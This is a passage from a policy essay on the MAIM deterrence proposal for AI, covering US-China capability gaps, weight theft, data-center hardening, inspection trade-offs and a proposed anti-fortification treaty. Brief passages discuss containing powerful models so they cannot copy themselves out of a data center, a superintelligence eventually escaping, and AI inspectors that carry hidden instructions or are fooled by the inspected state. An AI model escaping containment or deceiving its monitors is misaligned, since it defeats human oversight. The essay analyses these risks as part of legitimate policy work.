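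CAISI also measured the capability gap, which was already large at a lead of eight months, before any recursion. It used a method from exam scoring that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On the resulting scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

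The size of the lead also depends on the kind of work. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the June model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, matched an American model six months older overall. In hacking, it matched an American model only four months older. Hacking ability matters especially here because it is both a military capability and a means of sabotage.

A month later, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's own figures, in which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, found a much wider gap. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while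 the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In 41 separate hacking tasks, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The evaluators ran only a few tests, so these results are less reliable than CAISI's broader comparisons.

"Months behind" can mean how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models, or 8 points on its index. This compares open with closed models, not China with the United States, but several of the strongest open models are Chinese. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a follower would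 need about seven months to gain 8 points. This is longer than four months because the leader has recently moved faster than its average.

The second figure is the one MAIM requires, because it shows a government how long catching up would take. Most published figures are of the first kind, which can make the follower seem closer than it is. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model took 93 days to reach the level of an American model. But it scored about 46 to 47 on one index, still 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

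All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was in unreleased models, so the true American lead may be longer.

| Lead since 2023, by Epoch AI's index | Gap if research goes twice as fast | Gap if it goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (smallest) | 8 months of progress | 3 years and 4 months |
| 7 months (average) | 14 months | 5 years and 10 months |
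| 14 months (largest) | 28 months | 11 years and 8 months |

China has already been 14 months behind and, as far as anyone knows, did not attack an American data center. If a recursion only doubled the pace of progress, the average lead of seven months would become a gap of the same 14 months. Davidson's estimate of a two- to threefold speedup without further acceleration would give 14 to 21 months. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is therefore much stronger if automated research keeps accelerating.

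However, measuring the gap in years of progress may understate the danger. A 14-month lag had few military consequences when it was in chatbots, but it might put a country in serious trouble if it were in AI that designs weapons.

### Unequal compute and borrowed progress

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Five American companies own about five times as much compute as China has, although Chinese companies rent some of those chips.

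Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by building on American work. One method is distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic now make this harder. On November 19, 2026, the US government also began requiring licenses to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in foreign data centers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both restrictions as attacks on methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

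US restrictions may already be slowing Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Z.ai missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because distillation had become harder. The new rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute.

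If the follower's pace halves, its lag in months doubles, even though the capability gap is the same at first. A follower that needed seven months to reach the leader's current level would need 14. Moonshot's longer interval between releases does not prove that its pace would halve, since each one might be a bigger improvement.

The present lead is a poor guide to the leader's advantage during a recursion. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) asked whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down to work on safety. They separated the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. Suppose half of China's progress depends on new American models. If the United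 States stopped improving its models, China would need 14 months to close a seven-month lead. The United States could then give in to a threat of sabotage and pause for a year without falling behind.

The same dependence hurts China if the United States speeds up in secret, because nobody can distill a model that its developer keeps to itself. China would then need 14 months instead of seven to reach the level the United States was at when it began to speed up. If US research went ten times as fast, the gap would be almost 12 years of progress instead of six.

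The gap might keep growing even after China began its own recursion, because with a fifth of the compute China could run fewer AI researchers and experiments. If Chinese research went five times as fast as before and American research ten times, the gap would widen each year by another five years of progress at the old pace.

### Stealing the leader's model

A follower could avoid much of this by stealing the leader's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Wildeford and Delaney argue that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Delaney adds that if China could keep stealing models deep into a recursion, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have no need to attack.

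If the follower steals the leader's technology, the calculation above should use the time the theft takes instead of the time the follower needs for its own research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its research goes ten times as fast. One month after the recursion begins, the follower steals the automated researcher that started it and can use it equally well. The gap reaches 15 months of progress just before the theft, then drops to ten months and stays there instead of growing to five years. An early theft could help the follower more than destroying a data center would.

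A thief who only runs stolen models, and does no research with them, has to keep stealing new ones to keep up. A model stolen a month ago is ten months out of date, measured at the earlier pace of progress. If the thief succeeds every two months, the newest stolen model is never more than 20 months behind by that measure, but a single improvement in the leader's security could stop the thefts.

Stealing models also doesn't close a gap in compute, which Delaney gives as a reason China might fall behind even with the same models. If the leader can run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, a follower with a fifth of the compute can run about 20,000. The follower is much closer to the leader than it would be with no AI researchers, but the remaining gap may still be enough for the leader to pull ahead.

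Stealing the leader's AI can reduce a rival's fear of being dominated, but not its fear that someone will lose control of the AI. Two countries would then be running the same dangerous system, and the thief might know less about how to control it.

### States without a project of their own

MAIM is mutual only if the follower also has an AI project it would hate to lose, and China has several. If China sabotaged an American data center, the United States could do the same to a Chinese one, and China would lose time in a race it had some hope of winning. This gives China a reason to use its threat sparingly and to accept limits that apply to both countries.

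Russia could threaten American AI projects, but it has so little AI of its own to lose that a threat against Russian AI would hardly worry it. To deter a Russian attack, the United States would have to threaten something else, such as Russia's power grid or armed forces, which would extend the dispute beyond AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging their rivals or stealing their best models.

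Russia also has less to offer in a settlement. Delaney thinks the United States would give in more readily if China slowed its own AI development in return. Russia could promise not to attack and accept inspections, but stopping its own weak AI project would give the United States very little. An agreement that satisfied the United States and China could leave Russia facing two countries with much stronger AI.

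Delaney notes that China might see no need for an attack if it trusts its ability to catch up quickly. When the lead is small, the follower has a project worth protecting but less reason to sabotage the leader's, unless it expects recursive AI improvement to widen the gap. As the lead grows, the follower has more reason to attack and less to protect. Mutual deterrence is most plausible between these extremes, when the follower still hopes to compete but fears that it soon won't be able to.

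### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear weapons

Even a very large lead in AI capability might not let a state dominate a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that a state with sole access to superintelligence "might even" undermine nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney think rivals could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back after an attack.

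Delaney argues that a country can keep its nuclear command system disconnected from outside networks, so that a cyberattack cannot reach it. An attacker might instead send tiny drones to block the missile launchers with small explosions, but would be unlikely to disable every one. Dozens of warheads might remain, and the victim would probably launch them. The attacker would also have to finish its preparations before the victim noticed them and acted first.

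A calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable such an attack would have to be. Suppose a country has 500 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7 percent.

To have a 95 percent chance of disabling every warhead, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance of disabling each one. If 50 warheads survived the first attack and the attacker's missile defense stopped nine in ten of them, five would still get through.

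The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each warhead is lost independently of the others. One flaw in a command system could disable hundreds of warheads at once, and an AI far better than any human expert might find it. The defender also has to protect its forces against methods that nobody has thought of yet, which becomes harder as the capability gap widens. But interceptors and drones have to be built in factories, and a recursion in a data center would speed up manufacturing much less than research. A state several years ahead in AI might still need a long time to turn its ideas into weapons.

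The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which lets a state defeat its rivals with almost no losses of its own. Even if the United States could defeat China, it might prefer to keep trading with China and avoid even a small risk to American cities. But its rivals could not rely on this restraint, just as they could not rely on a promise of peaceful use.

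These doubts weaken the case that superintelligence must bring dominance, but they do not remove a rival's motive for sabotage. Russia's standing as a great power probably depends more on nuclear weapons than China's does, so Russia has more to fear from even a small chance of losing its nuclear deterrent. A government that put that chance at one in ten would still want to be able to sabotage American AI projects.

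## How visibility and vulnerability affect each other

To sabotage an AI project, a state has to find it and then damage it. Both are fairly easy at present because companies put enormous numbers of chips in a few places. A gigawatt campus is easy to spot by satellite and hard to shield from a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centers give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground.

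An attacker could stop a data center's computers by destroying the same cooling units and substations that reveal it in satellite images. A spy inside the network who can read the researchers' messages may also be able to alter their data.

A rival has to succeed at both steps, so

chance of stopping a bid = chance of noticing it × chance of disabling it.

Moderate losses of visibility and vulnerability can together greatly weaken deterrence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival notices 80 percent of bids for dominance and can disable 90 percent of those it notices, so it stops 72 percent. If projects are hidden and protected a little better, and the figures fall to 60 and 70 percent, the rival stops only 42 percent. Leaving aside further punishment, a bid would be worth attempting if the prize were worth more than about 3.6 times the cost in the first case, or about 1.7 times in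 the second.

### Why a threatened state would hide and harden

A state that knows its project is exposed has a reason to protect it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI companies, Thiergart (2025) argues that the incentive for sabotage will rise steeply as AI takes over AI research. A developer sabotaged at that point might never catch up, and Thiergart thinks the United States cannot accept being so vulnerable. Thiergart concludes that companies should harden their projects, whereas the supporters of MAIM start from much the same fear and hope that it will lead states to hold back.

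A state has several ways to do this, and they affect visibility and vulnerability differently.

| Measure | What a rival can still see | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small, hidden sites | Chip purchases, if it tracks them | The attacker does not know where to strike |
| Many large sites | Each site, but perhaps not that they work together | The attacker has to hit many more targets |
| Underground construction | The excavation, years before the site opens | Weapons may reach only the power and cooling |
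| Better computer security | Very little | Spying and cyberattacks both become harder |

Underground construction gives a rival years of notice, unlike improvements to computer security. The defender of MAIM who commented beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tries to build a large underground data center. This would be an unusually clear red line, because the excavation is visible to satellites and the attacker can strike before the protection is complete.

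Hendrycks and Khoja see two advantages for deterrence even if a rival hardens its projects against sabotage. Hardening takes money and effort that the rival could have put into research. If the rival also refuses to negotiate or to open its projects, other states learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider stronger action.

However, hardening is weak evidence of aggressive intentions, because peaceful owners have reasons to harden too. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and any company in the region might now want stronger roofs. Banks want good computer security, and so do companies that sell AI to them. A rival that treated every such improvement as a sign of aggression would raise many false alarms.

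Each country might harden against sabotage even if both would prefer that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* describes the usual case for racing, which it rejects, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The same illustrative payoffs can apply to hardening.

| | China stays exposed | China hardens |
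|---|---|---|
| United States stays exposed | 3 for each | United States 0, China 4 |
| United States hardens | United States 4, China 0 | 2 for each |

A country gets the payoff of 4 only if it finishes hardening before the other responds. If China can see an American bunker under construction, it can start its own or attack the site. The United States then does better with restraint, which gives it 3, than with hardening, which gives it 2. Two governments therefore have a reasonable chance of preventing slow, visible construction, but a much smaller chance of preventing security improvements that a company can make within weeks.

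Some analysts would accept the risks of hardening. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States also makes it hard for rivals to judge how advanced its AI is and where to strike. They call this risky but note that it keeps an American victory possible. Delaney recommends early hardening and investment in distributed training to those who would rather the United States race than submit to mutual deterrence.

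### What else an inspector learns

A state could instead reassure its rivals by letting them inspect its projects, but inspectors also learn things that would help in an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason states keep paying for arms races they could agree to avoid. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain these arms races, they say, because a state can prove it is complying by giving the other side enough access.

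In Coe and Vaynman's theory, monitoring has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that it detects cheating reliably enough that the monitored state complies. The security requirement is that it doesn't reveal so much that the other state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more access than is safe to give, no agreement is possible.

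Their model also shows how good monitoring has to be. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + d × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and d is the chance that monitoring detects work that has not yet succeeded. Success also reveals the cheating, so the term in square brackets is the total chance of exposure. S is what the two sides together save by having an agreement, so it is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of one round of work.

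In an invented case where λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, monitoring has to detect at least 44 percent of unfinished secret work. If the prize G rises to 90, it has to detect 78 percent. But if inspectors then come twice as often, and this halves both the chance of success λ and the cost k of each round, 37 percent per visit is enough. Frequent checks of moderate quality can therefore replace rare thorough ones. This matters for AI because a recursion could make so much progress between annual visits.

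One result of the model is encouraging for MAIM. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach an agreement, however much they could gain by cheating, because they could make monitoring as thorough as necessary. Agreement is hard because inspectors also learn things that are militarily useful.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of failure. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam. Without those inspections, Iraq could not convince the world that the programs had ended, and the doubt contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

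The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a more hopeful case. The missiles it banned traveled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed inspections. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere inspections", but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either, because they would give Soviet inspectors access to American military secrets.

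The negotiators then found a narrower method. American inspectors would have access to one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. The Soviet Union might still hide some violations, but both governments decided the method was transparent enough and much safer.

Coe and Vaynman give two conditions that make the trade-off worse. Inspections have to be more intrusive if the forbidden activity is small, quick or hard to distinguish from civilian work, and they are more dangerous if the site contains other secrets. For example, a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to inspect than a ban on making it into weapons, because production takes place in a few large plants, while weapons work can happen quickly at many military bases.

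By these standards, AI chips resemble nuclear material. They sit in large buildings, most of which belong to companies, and an inspector can count them without learning much else. A recursion is more like weapons work. It looks like ordinary computing, so an inspector may have to read the developer's code and research records to recognize it. Thiergart notes that an important algorithmic secret can be only a couple of lines of code. An inspector could memorize those lines, but not the design of a missile.

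In Coe and Vaynman's theory, information that helps an attacker is an unwanted result of inspection, whereas MAIM's supporters want rivals to be able to attack, as long as they do so only when a project becomes dangerous. But an inspector who learns where a company keeps the backup copies of its models makes an attack more effective even if the company is obeying every rule. The inspected state has to trust its rival to wait for a violation, even though inspections exist because the states distrust each other.

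### Means of attack that work only in secret

An adversary must know about a threat of sabotage to be deterred by it, but revealing how the sabotage would work can help the adversary prevent it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks, but tells nobody, so the device cannot deter an attack. The problem is worse with many real weapons, because telling an adversary about them allows the adversary to defeat them.

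Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military capabilities that can lose their effectiveness once the enemy learns of them. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a cyberattack may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw it exploits. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make its submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the ability, the United States needed years to recover even part of it.

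A state that has found a way to disable a rival's data centers has three choices. It can say nothing, but then the rival will not be deterred. It can announce that it has this ability without showing how, but the rival may not believe it. Or it can demonstrate the attack, but the rival will probably then fix the vulnerability.

This affects some steps of the escalation ladder much more than others. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks depend on secrecy, while missiles do not, because an owner cannot move a data center after learning that a missile can reach it. A state can therefore most safely reveal the means of attack that are most likely to start a war.

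A state with several hidden ways into a project can risk revealing one. Suppose it demonstrates one, the defender searches for the rest, and each has a 30 percent chance of surviving the search. If the attacker has two left before the search, the chance that at least one still works afterward is 51 percent. With eight left, it is 94 percent. These figures assume that each one's chance of surviving is independent of the others. If the defender responds by disconnecting the whole data center from outside networks, the attacker could lose all eight at once.

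*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. An AI company can often repair its software quickly, so a state would gain little by revealing a software flaw. Replacing a supplier of power equipment would take the company much longer, so a state might reveal that it could tamper with such equipment and still keep much of its threat.

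A state can also show what an attack does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective and apparently fed it false information about the technology. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure. In the case of AI, a state might cause a brief, harmless shutdown at a rival's data center without explaining it. The rival would learn that an attack was possible but would also start looking for the cause.

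Secrecy also causes problems within the attacking government. Green and Long explain that very few American officials know about all the country's secret capabilities. In some war games, organizers ask players to trust that an undisclosed weapon exists and will work, which one American war gamer called "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practiced with it in realistic conditions. A leader considering a missile strike might not know that a cyberattack was also available, or might reasonably doubt that it would work.

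The conflict is less severe for an attack on trust in a developer's models. A state that reveals it was inside the developer's network loses its access, but doubt about the models can continue to deter for some time.

### Security that stops criminals but not spies

MAIM seems to conflict with the nonproliferation policy in the same paper. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to have information security strong enough to stop rogue actors from stealing dangerous models, but they also rely on spies from rival states such as China getting into those same companies.

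Security can in principle stop criminals without stopping a state, because a state can try much harder. RAND has a scale of five security levels for AI developers. As Thiergart explains it, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is aimed at organized cybercriminals and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for a company that is a priority target of a state's cyber forces. Delaney advises supporters of MAIM not to aim for level 5, because rivals could then see more and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

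The same level of security can keep out most criminal groups but not a state that can make many more attempts. For example, if each attempt to break in has a 2 percent chance of success, a criminal group that has the resources for five attempts has about a 10 percent chance of getting in, while a state that makes 200 attempts has a 98 percent chance.

The separation disappears if AI makes attempts cheap. A criminal group that could afford 100 attempts would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Thiergart notes that in May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. As such tools improve, companies may need protection close to level 5 just to keep out criminals, which would also keep out most foreign spies.

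A rival's theft can also lead to further thefts. If Chinese intelligence steals an American model, a terrorist might then steal it from either of two places instead of one. Thiergart adds that a thief can remove the model's safety training. Visibility therefore poses less risk of proliferation if spies can read about a project without being able to copy its weights, but a company that cannot keep spies out of its network has little control over what they take.

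Disconnecting a data center from outside networks helps to contain the AI inside it but also shuts out foreign spies and saboteurs. Thiergart wants developers to treat powerful models as a new kind of insider threat and contain them so that they cannot copy themselves out of a data center. Thiergart thinks containment could delay a superintelligence's escape but not prevent it indefinitely. Most rivals would fear both domination and an escaped AI, so they should want to be able to spy on and sabotage the project but also want it sealed.

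In the United States, the SL5 Task Force is working toward level 5, the strongest security level. Thiergart leads it with Phil Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. According to Thiergart, the task force had about 40 members from across the industry in May 2025 and aimed to give American AI companies the option of level 5 security within three years. Thiergart informally estimated that most leading companies were then finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4.

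The work is difficult because the usual methods of government secrecy do not suit AI companies. Thiergart expects that dividing staff into strictly separate groups would slow research too much. Security clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not American citizens, and few would move to a remote desert site. Level 5 would also require much simpler computer systems, since every added component gives an intruder another possible way in. These obstacles support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that AI projects cannot quickly become secure without losing ground to competitors.

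The three-year deadline, counted from May 2025, falls in the spring of 2028. Several forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a recursion could begin while American companies were still open to foreign spies. This helps visibility in the short run. But China can also infer from the deadline roughly how long its access may last, which could tempt it to act before then.

### Inspectors, AI inspectors and remote sites

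Hendrycks and colleagues know that spying will not always be enough and propose several remedies. The simplest is to build data centers away from cities, which makes them easier to recognize and rivals less hesitant to strike them. Delaney also recommends separating these sites from critical military and civilian infrastructure. Remote sites make a project both more visible and more vulnerable, but the owner gains little unless its rivals accept the same exposure.

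Inspection could begin with the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification as one method, and it can work by timing signals. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away. This can help show that a chip is in the country its owner claims, but not what the chip is doing.

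Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors. An AI inside the data center would read the code and the commands running there, then report only whether the project was keeping the agreed limits. The AI could stay in the building permanently, whereas a human inspector would leave remembering any secret algorithms they had seen. It would resemble the INF sensor, which revealed one fact about each missile and nothing else. If AI inspectors worked, they would nearly remove the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

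Both countries would have to trust the AI inspector. The inspected country would worry that the AI contained hidden instructions to leak information or damage the project, so it would want to examine the AI first. But a close examination would also put that country in a good position to fool the inspector. An AI inside a declared data center also can't detect a recursion somewhere else, so the inspections would still depend on an accurate count of chips.

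Coe and Vaynman suggest that having a neutral organization run the inspections could ease the trade-off. But they warn that in Iraq, the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspection commission to gather its own intelligence. They also expect better sensors to help, because a state that can see enough from outside does not have to ask for access.

By 2026, methods for counting chips were much further along than methods for checking their use. Outsiders could already trace most advanced chips to an owner. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described work on verification as early but promising. That December, Delaney still listed it as research that governments should fund to give themselves the option of enforcing an agreement.

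METR's investigation of Anthropic was a friendly inspection in which the evaluators had inside access, yet they still produced only a wide range of estimates. Inspectors from a rival country would presumably see much less. Verification between adversaries therefore needs both better technology and agreed measures of what counts as a recursion.

### An agreement not to fortify

Another remedy is an understanding that neither side will protect its AI projects too well. Hendrycks and colleagues model this on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. A country with a good missile defense might think it could attack first and survive the retaliation, so both were safer if both remained vulnerable. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, and a 1974 protocol reduced this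 to one.

The treaty also protected visibility. Each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to detect. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites explain why the talks produced a treaty when a similar proposal had failed in 1964. They describe the treaty as an agreement that states could monitor without inspections.

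In an AI version, the United States and China might promise not to bury large data centers, surround them with air defenses or disguise their cooling equipment. The comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could also agree to keep their compute centralized even after technology allows them to disperse it. Satellites could check most of these promises, but not a promise to leave computer security weak, which no company could safely make because criminals would exploit the weakness too.

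The ABM Treaty lasted for 30 years, much longer than MAIM needs to last, and survived a serious violation. American intelligence found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. A radar of that size takes years to build, so the United States could protest without having to respond at once. Building a data center underground would give rivals similar notice, unlike a hidden improvement in computer security.

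The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left in June 2002. President George W. Bush said that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles, but the United States was unwilling to remain vulnerable to these other attackers.

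An agreement not to fortify AI projects would have this problem from the beginning, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from rogue actors. The two countries might agree on exceptions for computer security and small-scale air defense. But defenses against terrorists' drones would also stop some of a rival's drones, and each country would have to decide whether the other was using the exceptions honestly.

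### Whether threats can win the transparency they need

The largest difficulty with the remedies may be starting them. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that the argument for using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections is circular. A state that threatens to attack whenever its rival crosses a red line has to know when the rival has crossed it. If it needs inspections to know this, it cannot make a convincing threat until it already has them.

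A state could escape the circle by threatening to attack targets it can already see, such as AI projects that are not clearly dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival admits inspectors. Abecassis says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. Even if the threat worked, the inspections would need close scrutiny, because a government that admits inspectors under threat has a strong reason to mislead them.

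Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more gradual process. Espionage and sabotage come first, and fear of them gives governments a reason to build better verification sooner than they otherwise would. Better verification then allows more precise red lines, including earlier ones that leave more time to respond. Each country can see what its rival is doing, and a country that crosses a red line risks sabotage.

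This answers the strict form of the objection, because visibility is a matter of degree and each threat would rest on what states could already see. Today's satellites can support a threat against underground construction. A state could use that threat to obtain a register of chips, which could then support a threat against large undeclared clusters. The two countries would not need inspectors who could recognize a recursion until later.

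Abecassis would rather keep the red line permanently at chips or compute, where it is easiest to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja would let development continue and add red lines as verification improves, so their approach depends much more on verification eventually including inspections of what the chips are doing.

Fear of sabotage can also be a reason to hide a project rather than open it up. Suppose a closed project faces a 40 percent chance of attack and an attack works half the time, so its owner has a 20 percent chance of losing it. If the owner admits inspectors, the rival learns enough to make an attack work 90 percent of the time. Opening up then makes the project safer only if it lowers the chance of attack below about 22 percent. A rival that wants transparency therefore has to show that it will leave compliant projects alone, and a record of early or mistaken sabotage would make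 that hard to believe.

Building this confidence also takes time. The United States and the Soviet Union took about seven years to get from their first talks on intermediate-range missiles to the INF Treaty, and AI, unlike those missiles, could improve itself during negotiations. If AI begins to automate its own research in 2027, governments that wait until they are frightened to start negotiating will probably have to rely on spies and satellites when a mistake would be most dangerous.

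## Whether the threat restrains states or provokes them

A government that knows its AI project is exposed to sabotage may carry on anyway. MIRI's essay on the proposal lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the red line and the ability to carry out the threat, and the other three concern the two governments' judgment. The state making the threat must be willing to act on it, the threat must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must act on what it stands to gain or lose.

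One of the essay's examples is American policy on Taiwan. The United States does not say exactly how it would respond to a Chinese attack on the island, but it signals that it might intervene militarily and inflict severe economic damage. China could lose much of its trade and navy by attacking, but would keep them if it left Taiwan alone. A threat of sabotage works differently because its main target is the AI project, which a government would also give up by holding back.

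### Whether holding back costs as much as sabotage

Within days of the proposal's release, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that stopping its AI program would bring a state "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since it loses the program either way. A state that goes ahead at least has some chance of success.

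The force of the objection depends on how much AI a state can keep if it holds back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's ordinary AI is worth 30 to it, superintelligence would be worth another 100, and the project costs 10. Sabotage works 80 percent of the time and destroys everything. Going ahead is then worth

0.2 × (100 + 30) − 10 = 16.

If holding back means giving up all advanced AI, the country goes ahead, because holding back is worth nothing. But if it has to give up only fully autonomous AI research, it keeps the 30 and does better by holding back. The RAND objection is therefore strong against a threat to sabotage any advanced AI, and weaker against a threat limited to recursion, the red line Hendrycks favors.

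The objection returns in this example if the saboteur damages only the forbidden project and spares the country's ordinary AI, as a careful government would probably prefer. Going ahead is then worth 30 + 20 − 10 = 40, more than the 30 from holding back. A narrow attack is less likely to start a war, but the threat of such an attack also deters less.

The country might also fear that its rival will cheat. If it sees a 20 percent chance that the rival secretly builds superintelligence first, and would lose 100 if that happened, holding back is worth only 10. Going ahead is worth 16, even without counting any protection it gives against the rival. So a threat can restrain one country only if another threat restrains its rival, and both governments have to believe both threats.

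Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence at any cost, because growing pressure and the expense of hardening would slow it down. This is reasonable, but it means they concede most of the RAND argument about deterring such a state. They also do not believe a state would press on in practice if it expected such a robust response. Nobody has yet tested this judgment about how leaders behave on a government that thought superintelligence was close.

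### Self-defense or aggression

The RAND analysts also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They see the bid for total dominance as the coercive act, one that could count as an act of war, and a rival's threat to disrupt it as an attempt to keep some balance of power. They accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change once governments understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

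A government that regards sabotage as aggression is more likely to strike back. Norms might change as predicted, but they could easily lag behind the technology. The first country to attack a foreign company's data centers in peacetime would be acting under the old norms, against a victim that sees its project as business or national defense.

In Wildeford and Delaney's account of the case for MAIM, China would attack because it prefers the risk of war to American domination, and the United States would give way because it prefers conceding some AI development to war with China. But the United States would give way only if it found the concession tolerable. If its leaders thought that stopping would let China win, they would face the same choice as China, between being dominated and risking war, and might also choose to risk war.

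The prospect of retaliation affects whether an attack is worthwhile. For example, a government might put the chance of a real bid for dominance at 30 percent, roughly the share of true alarms in the earlier invented example. If the bid succeeded, the government would suffer 100 units of harm. Attacking would bring it 20 units, including harm from any retaliation. If the attack would prevent all the harm from a successful bid, it would reduce expected harm by 30 units, which is more than 20, so attacking would be worthwhile. If it would prevent only half, which is one way to count a delay, the reduction would be 15 units, and attacking would not be worthwhile.

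Now suppose the victim credibly threatens to double what the attacker stands to lose by attacking, to 40. An attack based on a 30 percent probability would no longer be worthwhile, even if it would avert the whole loss. If a second source raised the probability to 77 percent, the attack would avert an expected loss of 77 and still be worthwhile. A moderate threat of retaliation can thus discourage attacks based on weak evidence and leave well-founded ones possible, which is close to what supporters of MAIM want. A threat large enough to deter every attack would also protect a real bid for dominance.

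### Striking because the other side may strike

In international relations, a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack is meant to stop an attack that seems imminent. Supporters of MAIM use both words for sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it "preventive" in the summary of their paper. Preemption in the strict sense raises a separate danger, that each country will attack because it expects the other to. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

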